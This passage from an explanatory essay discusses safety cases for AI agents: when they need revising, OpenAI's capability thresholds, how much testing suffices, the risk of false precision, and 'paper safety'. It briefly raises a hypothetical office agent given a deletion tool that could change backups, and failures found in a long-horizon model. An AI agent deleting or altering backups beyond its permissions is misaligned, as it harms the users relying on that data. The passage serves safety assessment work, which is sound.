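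Developers also need rules for deciding when an argument is out of date. Blockport's *OpenAI releases Frontier Governance Framework for enterprises* reports that OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* requires the company to revise a model's safety report if further training changes the model's capabilities or new integrations increase the risk. A new tool for the office agent could be such an integration.

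OpenAI has also proposed that companies demonstrate adequate safeguards whenever a model is about to cross a capability threshold. InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026) reports that the thresholds would be based mainly on perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text. OpenAI's chief scientist acknowledges that perplexity does not capture improvements from step-by-step reasoning. Perplexity would also stay the same if the model were given a deletion tool, because the model itself would not change.

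Feakins and colleagues note that the International AI Safety Report, a review of the evidence on advanced AI, takes its definition of a safety case partly from *Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024). Under that definition, a safety case is a structured argument that a system is safe enough to deploy in a given way. The definition does not specify how much testing is enough.

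### Do explicit claims give false precision?

A safety argument should state its coverage explicitly, mainly so that other people can find out if the statement is wrong. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (July 2026) described failures that existing tests had missed, which appeared when staff used a model built for long-running tasks. OpenAI paused access and used the failures to design new tests. Those failures don't contradict a claim that a model has been "extensively tested", but a claim limited to runs of 20 calls would plainly not have covered a model that works for much longer.

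Huo and colleagues include a related item in their checklist for organizations that deploy agents. They recommend reporting the variety of trajectories and the failure modes that the tests covered, along with the pass rate, because people who rely on an agent need to know how thoroughly it was tested.

The objection to stating a number is that it can make a guess look like a measurement. Barrett and colleagues acknowledge that the fictional robot company's limit of 1 in 10,000 has no derivation. By the rule of three, supporting it with sampling alone would take 30,000 three-month periods without harm, or 7,500 years of use. The external reviewers of Google DeepMind's case leave numerical estimates out of their main findings and grade the evidence in words, from strong confirmation to disconfirmation. They explain that the probabilities would be highly subjective, the pieces of evidence overlap,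 and the main disputes are about whether the tests measure the right abilities and whether the results carry over to real use.

This is a good objection to giving a single probability that an agent is safe, but not to stating what the testers did. The office agent's statement gives a count of 3,000 runs, and the 95 per cent follows from that count if the runs are independent. Whether November's requests will resemble October's is a judgment, so the statement describes the requests in words and gives no probability that they will stay the same.

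Developers may also write a safety case to justify a decision they have already made. Feakins and colleagues call this "paper safety", and argue that a safety case should guide decisions throughout development. In their comparison, an aircraft engine is safe to use because of the engineering decisions behind it, and tests such as firing birds into the engine are only one part of the argument. For the office agent, the corresponding decision is to deny its account permission to change the backup, which a developer can do before running any tests.
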